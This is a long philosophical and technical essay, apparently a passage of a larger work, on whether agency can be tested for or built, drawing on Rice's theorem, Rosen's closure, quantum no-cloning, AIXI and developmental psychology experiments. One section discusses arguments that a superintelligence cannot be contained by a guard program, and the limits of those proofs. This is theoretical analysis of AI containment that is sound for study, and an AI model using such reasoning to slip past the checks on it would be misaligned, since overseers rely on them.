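In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own code. If H outputs "halts", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D halts. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it ran for ever, so H cannot exist.

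Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which output the program gives for each input, and *trivial* if every program has it or none does. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is *undecidable*, meaning that no checker halts with the right answer for every program.

If agency depends only on policy, then pursuing a goal is a semantic property. Suppose a robot ant has a control program that receives what the ant senses and returns a movement. Let G be a control program that everyone agrees pursues sugar, and let M be any program with an input x. We can then build a new control program that does two things.

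1. Run M on x and ignore the result.
2. Then do whatever G would do.

If M halts on x, the new program gives the same outputs as G, so it is after sugar. If M runs forever, step 2 never begins, so the robot never moves and isn't after anything. A checker that could always determine whether a control program is after sugar could therefore determine whether M halts on x, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property, but if a program that never responds has the property, G must be a program that lacks it.

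Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use the same construction but replace step 2 with an instruction to harm people. A checker for harmful programs would then solve the halting problem, provided that running M does no harm itself. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, because it could run any program and its input could be as complex as the world. They add that people may not know when such a machine has arrived, because by Rice's theorem it is also undecidable whether a machine displays superintelligence.

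However, they define containment strictly, as requiring a guard that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. The proof doesn't rule out a guard that stops everything it cannot prove harmless, including some harmless programs. Rice's theorem likewise allows a test for agency that sometimes returns "don't know" and is otherwise always right. The theorem doesn't determine how often such a test would have to return "don't know" for ants and thermostats.

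### What a program computes and how it computes it

The robot in the proof may run M for a billion years before its first step. Its program still counts as equivalent to G under Rice's theorem, because the two give the same outputs. Yet few people would say that a robot is seeking sugar if it stands still for a billion years.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) bases a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues on this kind of case. Fox defines a trait as any set of machines. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes a machine, it also includes every machine that computes the same function. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. For example, having exactly ten internal states is not a semantic trait, and a program can check for it by counting the states.

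Fox then proves that no trait with a time limit is semantic. Suppose that every machine with some trait finishes within t(n) steps on inputs of length n. Adding a long enough pointless loop to one of these machines makes it take more than t(n) steps without changing the function it computes. If the trait were semantic, the slower machine would still have it, which contradicts the time limit.

Fox conjectures that a system must answer within some time limit to count as intelligent. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, however good the answers were. He also doubts that containment is semantic, meaning that it depends only on a program's input-output behaviour. Two machines could give the same harmless output, but if one of them first wrote a secret into its memory and then erased it, anyone who read the memory in between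 would learn the secret.

Defenders of many theories of agency can give the same reply. Suppose one robot finds sugar by consulting an internal map, while another makes the same movements by looking each one up in an enormous table. A theory that counts only the first robot as an agent is about how a program works, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

Fox concludes only that the question is open, and this caution is right, because a property can escape Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. For example, no checker can tell in every case whether a control program ever consults its map, since the program might run M first and consult the map only if M halts. A time limit doesn't always help either. Suppose a robot spends n steps running M before its nth movement, then heads for sugar unless M has already halted. Each of its first million movements takes at most about a million steps,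 so it never stands still for long. But it seeks sugar for ever only if M never halts, and no checker can tell that in every case. If agency required only a thousand movements towards sugar, anyone could check for it by running the program for a thousand movements.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and limits on time, memory and other resources. Majumdar then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly certify which agents are generally intelligent, and that an AI system therefore cannot certify itself. On this view, a plan for an AI to improve itself repeatedly is ill-posed if it relies on the AI checking that each new version is still generally intelligent.

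The budget undermines the proof because Majumdar considers only agents that stay within it, whereas the proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that run an arbitrary M before doing anything else. Many of those programs would exceed any budget, so they are not among the agents Majumdar considers. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner can run each agent on each task until the budget runs out and then read off the scores. The question might be undecidable for an infinite list, but showing that would take a different proof. Even if no procedure is right about every agent, an AI that improves itself needs to be right only about its own next version, which it could design to be easy to check.

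### A thermostat

A simple thermostat reads the temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 40. It turns the heater on below 18 degrees, turns it off above 22, and otherwise leaves it as it is. There are 41 possible readings and two heater states, so a table with 82 rows describes everything the thermostat can do. It is decidable whether the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, because a program can check every row.

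The same is true in principle of any device with a fixed amount of memory, because it has a finite number of states. In practice there can be too many to list. A digital thermostat with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible memory states, or about 10^2466, so engineers read the code and reason about it instead, as they would if the memory were unlimited.

Rice's theorem does not stop them, because it only rules out a single method for checking every program. As Fox points out, it does not imply that any particular program is beyond analysis. Someone could build a thermostat that runs M before it turns on the heater, and no checker could handle such thermostats for every possible M. But an ordinary thermostat would be no harder to understand than before.

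Halting is undecidable in general, but case-by-case work has shown which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. Turing machines are the simple imaginary computers that Turing used in his proof, and about 17 trillion of them are this size. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that researchers believed about 40 of these machines never halt but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the last of them with a computer-checked proof. The longest-running machine of this size that does halt takes 47,176,870 steps.

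Such work is not guaranteed to succeed every time. For any fixed set of true axioms, some programs run for ever even though the axioms cannot prove that they do. Otherwise, a search through all possible proofs would solve the halting problem. But nothing suggests that thermostats or ants are among the hard cases.

The thermostat is a hard case for theories of agency, but for another reason. Someone who has read all 82 rows may still wonder whether keeping a room warm counts as pursuing a goal. That depends on which theory of agency is correct, and a program can only apply the theory it is given. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a test for agency only if the test must use behaviour alone and be right about every possible program, including programs with unlimited time and memory.

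Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, treats undecidability as a mark of agency instead of an obstacle to recognising it, and argues that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states of its own, acts partly on the basis of those states, and both senses and changes its environment. A simple thermostat arguably meets these conditions, since what it does at 20 degrees depends on whether the heater is already on. But a thermostat is a finite machine, and Azadi notes that questions about the behaviour of finite machines are decidable. The proof gets undecidability from the further assumption that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. These include imitating a universal computer by using the environment as memory, which an ant looking for sugar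 doesn't need to be able to do.

### Rosen's loop

The claim that no algorithm could be an agent goes back largely to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who developed his account of organisms from 1958 onwards and summed it up in *Life Itself* (1991). Rosen wanted to know what makes the parts of an organism.

A cell's metabolism f turns nutrients A into products B. The enzymes that carry out the metabolism wear out, so the cell needs a repair process Φ that makes new ones from the products. But the repair process wears out too, and something must renew it. As *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains, there are only two ways out of this puzzle. Either there is an endless series of repairers, which no cell could contain, or the network as a whole repairs its own repairers. Rosen chose the second and let the products B do the work of renewing Φ. This gives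 three equations, which *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) sets out in essentially this form:

B = f(A),  f = Φ(B),  Φ = B(f)

Rosen described organisms as "closed to efficient causation". An efficient cause, in Aristotle's sense, is whatever makes a thing, as a sculptor makes a statue. A cell takes in materials from outside, but it makes all of its own production machinery, whereas a thermostat is made in a factory.

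Rosen argued that an algorithm can capture some aspects of a system with such a loop but never the whole of it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, endorse this argument and compare it to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful and consistent system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved. They stress that the parts of a cell make one another, so none can start working until the others are there. They think a computer program can imitate this kind of organisation but cannot have it.

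Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, replied by writing Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which everything is a function and any function can take any function, including itself, as input. The lambda calculus can express exactly the computations that a Turing machine can perform, so if the loop can be written in it, the loop is not in itself uncomputable. Another version of their paper, *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, concludes that there is no obstacle in principle to simulating such a system on a computer.

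A one-line program can satisfy all of Rosen's equations, so their circularity alone does not prevent this. In many programming languages, one can write a function X that ignores its input and returns X. If f, Φ and B are all X, the first equation holds because X applied to A gives X, and the other two hold because X applied to X gives X. Since f, Φ and B are the same function, none of them has to exist before the others.

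This function is neither alive nor an agent, so the equations must leave out something important about organisms. Mossio and colleagues discuss whether closure captures everything relevant about living systems. Rosen did ask for more than the equations, including that the loop could close in only one way. But anyone defending his conclusion has to identify a condition that organisms meet and prove that programs cannot meet it.

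Other critics have found further gaps in Rosen's argument. According to *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017), the function that renews Φ has to be added as a postulate, although Rosen suggested that it follows from the rest of the construction. *Integral Biomathics* reports the objection that Rosen's proof concerns too narrow a class of machines, which does not match a realistic account of artificial life. *Closing the Loop* (2024) cites Korbak's observation that Rosen's systems are general enough to include computational models, which is a difficulty if those systems are meant to show what computation leaves out.

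### The argument from relevance

Besides drawing on Rosen, Jaeger and colleagues argue that before an organism can solve a problem, it must pick out what is relevant in its surroundings, and that no algorithm can fully do this. An algorithm works in what they call a small world, where someone has already fixed the possible states, actions and goals. An organism lives in a large world, where endlessly many features might matter and the relevant ones share no common property, so nobody can list them in advance. Treating the choice of features as another search problem doesn't help, because someone must then decide where that search should look, and so on without end. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the process they use is not an algorithm.

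The weak point is the step from "nobody can list the relevant features in advance" to "no algorithm can pick them out". Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium makes this step look doubtful. A bacterium finds sugar by changing direction less often when the sugar concentration is rising. They describe this as an evolved automatism that involves no awareness and very little flexibility. A program could follow the same short, simple rule. Bacteria follow it because natural selection killed those that responded to the wrong things, so a bacterium does not have to work out for itself that sugar matters.

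They would probably answer that the rule is only a small part of the explanation, because evolution keeps producing new ways of living that nobody could have specified beforehand. That may be true, but the argument is then about evolution over many generations, and it no longer shows that any particular bacterium does something an algorithm could not.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can mimic the way organisms pick out what is relevant, which makes their claim hard to test. When an AI system turns a vague request into a precise plan, for instance, it appears to be deciding what matters, but they can call this, and anything else the system does, mere mimicry.

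Jaeger and colleagues claim that algorithms cannot capture an organism completely, which could mean two things. It may mean only that every model leaves something out. This is true, but it is also true of models of rocks, so it cannot distinguish agents from other things. Or it may mean that organisms do things no computer could reproduce, however much time and memory it had. Jaeger and colleagues recognise that this would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can.

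Fox defends that thesis. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs all physical systems. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. The argument is not a proof, since the final laws of physics are unknown, and a simulation of a random process yields probabilities instead of the exact outcome. But Jaeger and colleagues say their account is fully compatible with the known laws of physics. If it is, and if Fox is right about those laws, then a large enough computer could simulate a bacterium to any desired accuracy.

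Jaeger and colleagues say that the simulated bacterium would not be an agent, because a program has only the purposes that people give it. A real bacterium has a goal of its own, staying alive, because it must keep rebuilding itself or die. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue similarly about consciousness, and compare a computer model of a mind to a weather model, which can forecast a storm without being one. The comparison is fair for some things but not others, since a simulated storm produces no rain but a simulated calculator really does add. Whether agency is more like raining or adding depends on what agency is, and computability theory cannot settle that.

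The conclusion that programs are not agents therefore rests on a premise about agency, namely that only something that makes and maintains itself can have goals of its own. Someone who thinks that agency consists in reliably bringing about a result in many different circumstances will reject this premise, and will have no reason to deny that a program could be an agent. (AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, is uncomputable too, but because of the calculations its definition demands, which is a separate matter.)

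Even if the premise is correct, it doesn't prevent anyone from recognising agents. Jaeger and colleagues hold that every organism is an agent and no machine is, so on their theory an observer can test for agency by checking whether a thing makes and maintains itself. By this test, a bacterium is an agent but a thermostat isn't.

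## Whether a physical system can be the agent that theory describes

The other way to implement a theory of agency is to build a system that fits it. The laws of physics may not allow such a system, or the definition may require more computation than any machine can perform. A 2025 theorem raises a physical obstacle for purely quantum agents, and AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, requires too much computation.

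### Three conditions for agency

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require three things of an agent.

- It can build a world-model, an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them.
- It can use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions.
- It can reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average desirability of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

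In one example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 80%, getting wet has a utility of −10, and exercise has a utility of 5. Walking therefore has a utility of −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3.

To compare walking with taking the bus, the person has to use the same information twice, once to imagine each. This amounts to copying the information, which a brain or an ordinary computer can do easily but a quantum system cannot always do.

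### The no-cloning theorem

A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has two perfectly distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, and measuring it then gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Between measurements, quantum evolution is linear, so a process that turns |0⟩ into A and |1⟩ into B turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into αA + βB.

Suppose a machine can copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank qubit, so that |0⟩ becomes |00⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |11⟩. By linearity, it turns the superposition into

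α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two separate copies of the superposition would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + βα|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

The two expressions match only if α or β is zero. For instance, if both outcomes are equally likely, measurements on the machine's two qubits always agree, whereas measurements on two real copies would disagree half the time. So no machine can copy every quantum state.

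The machine still copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly. More generally, a machine can copy any state known in advance to belong to a particular *basis*, a set of perfectly distinguishable states. Large objects are normally in such states because of decoherence, the process by which constant interaction with the surroundings leaves an object, for practical purposes, in one of a few stable states. For example, a cup is on the table or on the floor, and anyone can record which.

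Adlam and colleagues call a system purely quantum if it evolves without decoherence or collapse (the abrupt change textbooks associate with measurement). They assume that neither the agent nor its environment has a preferred basis.

### Where a quantum agent needs copies

Such an agent has trouble building its world-model because it cannot copy an unknown state from its environment. It can swap the state into its memory, but this leaves it with a perfect model of a state the environment is no longer in.

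The agent might live among many systems that happen to be in the same state, so it could take one and learn about the rest from it. But it would have to try out its possible actions on the copies it takes, and each trial uses up a copy. If it instead applies two actions in superposition to a single copy, the result is a sum of two outcomes with no record of which action produced which, so the agent learns nothing about what to do.

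### Does an unlimited supply of copies help?

Adlam and colleagues next suppose that the agent can have as many perfect copies as it wants. It could then meet the first two conditions, but they argue that it would still fail the third.

Suppose the agent wants to put a qubit into the state |0⟩ and can either leave the qubit alone or flip it, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. It first tries both actions on test copies, leaving one alone and flipping another. If the first test gives |0⟩ and the second gives |1⟩, it should leave the real target alone. If the results are reversed, it should flip the target. A circuit can follow both rules, but the test results are usually superpositions, and by linearity the circuit then produces a superposition of leaving the target alone and flipping it. The target also becomes entangled with the test qubits, so it no longer has a definite state of its own.

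For example, suppose the target qubit gives 0 with probability 3/4. The agent should leave it alone, in which case it passes a test for |0⟩ with probability 0.75. This probability is called the *fidelity*. The circuit that Adlam and colleagues built achieves a fidelity of only 0.625, because part of the superposition flips the target and part applies a mixture of the two actions.

The proof that no circuit of this kind can always choose the better action allows only one test per action. An agent with unlimited copies could run more. Suppose it uses 101 copies and acts on whether 0 or 1 is more common among them. A reversible circuit can count the 0s and 1s and apply the corresponding action without any measurement or collapse. In the example, more than 99.99% of the probability then falls on the right choice, and the fidelity is almost exactly 0.75. If the two actions are nearly equally good,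 the agent needs more copies to tell them apart, but the loss from choosing wrongly is also smaller.

Linearity therefore rules out a perfect choice, but the third condition requires only a reliable one. Adlam and colleagues themselves say that an agent need not take the best action every time. The shortage of copies is the more serious obstacle.

### Approximate copies and trial circuits

An agent with one unknown qubit can make imperfect clones of it, but the clones get worse as the agent makes more of them to compare more actions. The best machine that works equally well on every state produces two clones, each with a fidelity of 5/6 to the original. For M clones the fidelity is (2M + 1)/(3M), which is 7/9 for three clones and approaches 2/3 as M grows. By comparison, a qubit chosen at random has an average fidelity of 1/2.

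Adlam and colleagues tested four circuits on 26 states spread fairly evenly over the possible states of a qubit. The goal was always |0⟩.

| Actions the circuit tests | Qubits used | Worst fidelity with perfect copies | Average | Best | Average with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip (and otherwise leave alone) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Leave alone, flip | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
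| Leave alone, flip, one other operation | 4 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Leave alone, three rotated flips | 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, the circuits do about as well with clones as with perfect copies, because they can exploit correlations between the clones. Adlam and colleagues do not count this as deliberation, since entangled clones are not separate world-models. They also consider an average of about 2/3 too low for agency, though they think someone might design a better circuit.

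The averages look less poor when compared with the best possible result. An agent that always chose correctly between flipping a qubit and leaving it alone would average only about 0.74 on the same 26 states, because most of them are some distance from |0⟩ whether or not they are flipped. The circuit in the first row, which makes a single test, also does exactly as well as someone who measures one copy and acts on the result, so a classical agent with equally few copies would have no advantage on this task.

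### What the quantum theorem leaves open

Adlam and colleagues accept that a classical agent could not copy unknown quantum states either, and that their results are also a problem for such an agent in a purely quantum environment. The difficulty therefore comes at least as much from the environment as from what the agent is made of. An ant looking for sugar never faces such an environment, because decoherence has already given the sugar a definite location.

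Conversely, if the environment's states belong to a basis that the agent knows, a circuit can satisfy all three conditions with a fidelity of 1, even though nothing in it collapses. Adlam and colleagues call this the classical limit of quantum agency. They also exempt agents in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which collapse never happens and decoherence divides the world into many branches. Agents in those branches have a preferred basis, so they can copy what they need. In both cases the system follows quantum laws throughout, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because "purely quantum" also means having no preferred basis.

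The theorem mainly threatens theories that locate human thought in delicate quantum states. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's theory, for example, attributes consciousness to quantum events in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Adlam and colleagues argue that if the quantum part of the brain has no information about the basis in which information reaches it, it cannot copy that information in order to deliberate. If it does have information about the basis and works like their circuit, an ordinary computation would do just as well.

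Looser definitions of agency are unaffected. A system that applies a fixed rule to each input, like a thermostat, performs one calculation and needs no copies. Many physicists use "agent" in roughly this sense, for a device that carries out a strategy in response to its inputs. According to *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories* (2021), a quantum agent of this kind can follow a strategy with less memory than a classical one, and the advantage can grow without limit. In *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) show that a strategy that takes more memory than another for a classical agent may take less than the other for a quantum agent. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) compares the energy that quantum and classical agents use.

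Some very simple agents of this kind already exist. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran several on an IBM quantum computer as reversible circuits. One agent records whether a qubit is 0 or 1 and guesses what it will be after a known rotation. It should be right 75% of the time and was right 71.5%. Another bets on the second result, staking 1/4 if it first recorded a 0 and 3/4 if it recorded a 1. It placed the correct stake in 91.8% of cases where it recorded a 0 and 98.7% of cases where it recorded a 1.

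The betting agent acts on a record while remaining in superposition, but it doesn't deliberate, because the experimenters worked out its strategy beforehand. Adlam and colleagues deny that a purely quantum system could deliberate with such a record. Yet the record is a definite 0 or 1 in each part of the superposition, so a larger circuit could copy it and compare actions within each part. Adlam and colleagues would presumably reply that this circuit has a built-in basis and so isn't purely quantum. Laux and Cavalcanti hope that physicists will eventually run a human-level AI in this way, and such an AI could rely on the same built-in basis.

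The theorem has received little published response. Ghose (2026), in *What Kind of World Supports Darwinian Evolution?*, accepts it and extends the idea to natural selection. Although evolution doesn't deliberate, it needs stable records such as genes, a way to copy them with occasional errors, and a way to discard the failures. Ghose argues that none of this is well defined until something has picked out a basis for copying.

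### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a formal gold standard for artificial general intelligence. At each step t, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could generate, including random ones, and gives more weight to the simpler ones:

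ξ(e‖a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e‖a)

Here ν(e‖a) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e in response to the actions a, K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and the sum runs over all the environments. AIXI then plans up to some final step m and takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step:

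a_t = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e‖a)

Each sum runs over the percepts that might come next, and each max over the actions AIXI could then take.

The weights change with experience. Suppose only two environments are possible. In the first, which takes 8 bits to describe, a button gives a reward at random half the time. In the second, which takes 10 bits, the button always gives a reward. AIXI starts by giving the first environment four times the weight of the second. After three rewards in a row, which have a one in eight chance in the first environment, it gives the second twice the weight of the first.

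No computer can run AIXI exactly. The list of environments includes programs that eventually run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of these because, as Turing showed, the halting problem is undecidable. A computer can only approach the correct weights by running the programs for longer and longer.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI, which sits outside its environment, to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running the player. Nothing that happens in the environment can change AIXI's decision rule. Its choices are also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those environments could contain AIXI. A common worry is that a robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on its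 own head to see what happens, because it could not represent the possibility that its thinking takes place there.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

Many people assumed that AIXI fails as an *embedded* agent, one that is part of the world it acts on. In a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Wyeth (2025) says he looked for a solid formal proof of this but could not find one. He and Hutter therefore studied the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its own actions and percepts as a single sequence and tries to predict both with the same kind of program, as if one set of laws produced both.

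Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses a world that echoes back whichever bit the agent outputs. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. If the echo world takes 10 bits to describe, ordinary AIXI gives the whole sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 2^(−10), however long the sequence is, so it cannot keep making large errors. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero, so joint AIXI can fail to learn even this very simple world.

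The positive result concerns a small change to the same agent. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. It might give 0.6 to the echo and 0.1 to the opposite symbol, leaving 0.3 for there being no next symbol. Normalising divides the first two by their total of 0.7, which makes them about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, joint AIXI's predictions eventually become correct in any computable world without randomness, whatever actions it takes.

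Together, the two results show that the original agent fails on the echo world because it keeps giving weight to the possibility that the sequence is about to end. It cannot be giving lasting weight to the wrong symbol, because normalising fixes the failure.

Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. The harmful actions in the negative result come from an imaginary adversary and form a sequence that no computer could generate. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never pick those. The positive result covers only worlds without randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to worlds with it. It also concerns prediction, and an agent can correctly predict the results of its actions without having explored enough to find the best actions.

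### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, a version that other researchers proposed in 2015. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, like the program D in Turing's proof. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering such questions at random. An agent with this oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. A computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, though reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power.

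Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions along with their percepts. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among those it considers, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet when several agents are predicting each other. If Ann adds Bob's strategy to the list she considers, her own best strategy may change. Bob then has to add her new strategy to his list, which may change his best strategy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues resolve this regress by proving that a predictor exists which can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

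An agent that predicts itself can also choose differently from one that treats its choice as separate from the world. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. If it is certain that they will match, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it thinks they will match 90% of the time, it expects 2.7 and 1.4. An agent must belong to the world it is predicting to reason this way, and philosophers disagree about whether doing so is rational.

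These agents still consider every computable universe, so no real machine can run them exactly. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had gone further. It defines a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. In its most extreme version, an agent is just a string of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they suspect it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

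### Agency, or one model of it?

The quantum theorem depends on a demanding model of agency, which Adlam and colleagues argue is not arbitrary. A system could look up the right action in a table instead of deliberating, but in a complicated environment the table would be impossibly large. They also cite a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that any system able to pursue distant goals in a complex environment must in effect contain a predictive model of that environment. If all sophisticated agents need world-models, the theorem matters for more than one definition of agency. However, it applies only where states are unknown, copies are scarce and nothing supplies a basis, so it does not rule out building a deliberating agent from ordinary electronics.

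The results about AIXI are narrower still. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build an agent that weighs every computable environment and plans perfectly. But an agent that considers a thousand environments and plans a few steps ahead is possible, and in 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a computable approximation of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter's negative result does not rule out every embedded version of AIXI, because normalising the probabilities avoids it. People do not weigh every computable environment either, so anyone who counts people as agents cannot use AIXI as the definition of an agent.

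## The counter-argument: people recognise agents

Gietelink Oldenziel thought a very general barrier unlikely because people can discern agency. His remark expands into a short argument.

1. People can usually tell agents from things that are not agents.
2. People are physical systems.
3. Therefore some physical systems can usually tell agents from things that are not agents.

If a theorem implies that no physical system can do something people do every day, we can know that at least one of its assumptions is false of the real world without knowing which. For example, someone who has watched a bumblebee fly can reject a calculation that bumblebees cannot fly before finding the error.

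But people's success at recognising agents does not show how to build a system that recognises them, just as watching a bumblebee does not teach anyone how to build an aeroplane. Their success does not even show that a computer could recognise agents, unless a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can. Nor does it show that people go by behaviour alone, since someone looking at an ant also sees its legs and antennae and knows that it is an insect.

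People also recognise ants without consulting a theory of agency, so the argument does not establish that anyone can turn a particular mathematical definition into a working test. If we defined an agent as whatever people recognise as one, the first premise would be true by definition, but we would learn nothing about ants from it.

On any other definition, the first premise is a factual claim, and checking it means comparing people's judgements with the truth. Many experiments on the subject show only that people agree with one another. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because everyone can make the same mistake, as people do with optical illusions.

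### A fight between cardboard triangles

In the best-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by cutting the shapes out of cardboard and moving them slightly between exposures.

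They asked 34 women to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. All 33 wrote that the triangles fought and that the large one chased the other two shapes.

Heider and Simmel told the 36 participants in a second group to treat the shapes as people, so their answers do not show what people see unprompted, but they do show how far the participants agreed. Of the 36, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar, but they disagreed about why the triangles fought. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

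Another 44 women watched the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied more. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him.

Heider and Simmel said they were not studying whether the responses were correct. The 33 women's descriptions were wrong if taken literally, because cardboard triangles do not fight. But the women may have been recounting the story they thought the film told, as anyone might after watching a cartoon. Somebody had also moved the shapes on purpose. Either way, the responses show that people share a strong tendency to see agents, but not that they see agents only where agents exist.

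### Infants and needless detours

The tendency appears in the first year of life. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation of two circles, one small and one large, with a rectangle standing between them. Again and again, the small circle jumped the rectangle to reach the large one. (The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires.) The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Sometimes the small circle still jumped, and sometimes it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that an event has violated an infant's expectations.

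*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same result for nine-month-olds. Csibra and Gergely think infants expect a thing with a goal to take the most sensible route that its surroundings allow. Jumping is sensible only while the rectangle is in the way. Infants seem to rely on this principle before they can talk, and it closely resembles step 2 of the Intentional Agency Experiment, the step that Worley doubted.

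People may recognise agents without thinking about minds at all. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. They argue that infants start by linking actions, outcomes and obstacles, and only later add beliefs and desires. They admit that their experiments cannot rule out that infants attribute desires from the start. They also found that infants reacted the same way when the moving shape did not set off by itself or give any other sign of being alive.

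A newer experiment supports the basic finding. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds watched a character approach an object after a helper had cleared the direct path. They looked longer when the character took a needless detour. The data were about 324 times as probable if infants expect efficient movement as if they do not, a ratio called the Bayes factor.

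An animated circle has no goal for infants to be right or wrong about, so none of these experiments measures accuracy.

### When someone knows the true intention

To measure accuracy, experimenters need to know the right answer. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) therefore assigned the intentions. They told pairs of German adults which of six interactions to act out, such as one person chasing while the other fled, or one guarding while the other tried to invade. Each person sat at a separate computer and used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around a shared screen. Other people then watched recordings and said which interaction they were seeing.

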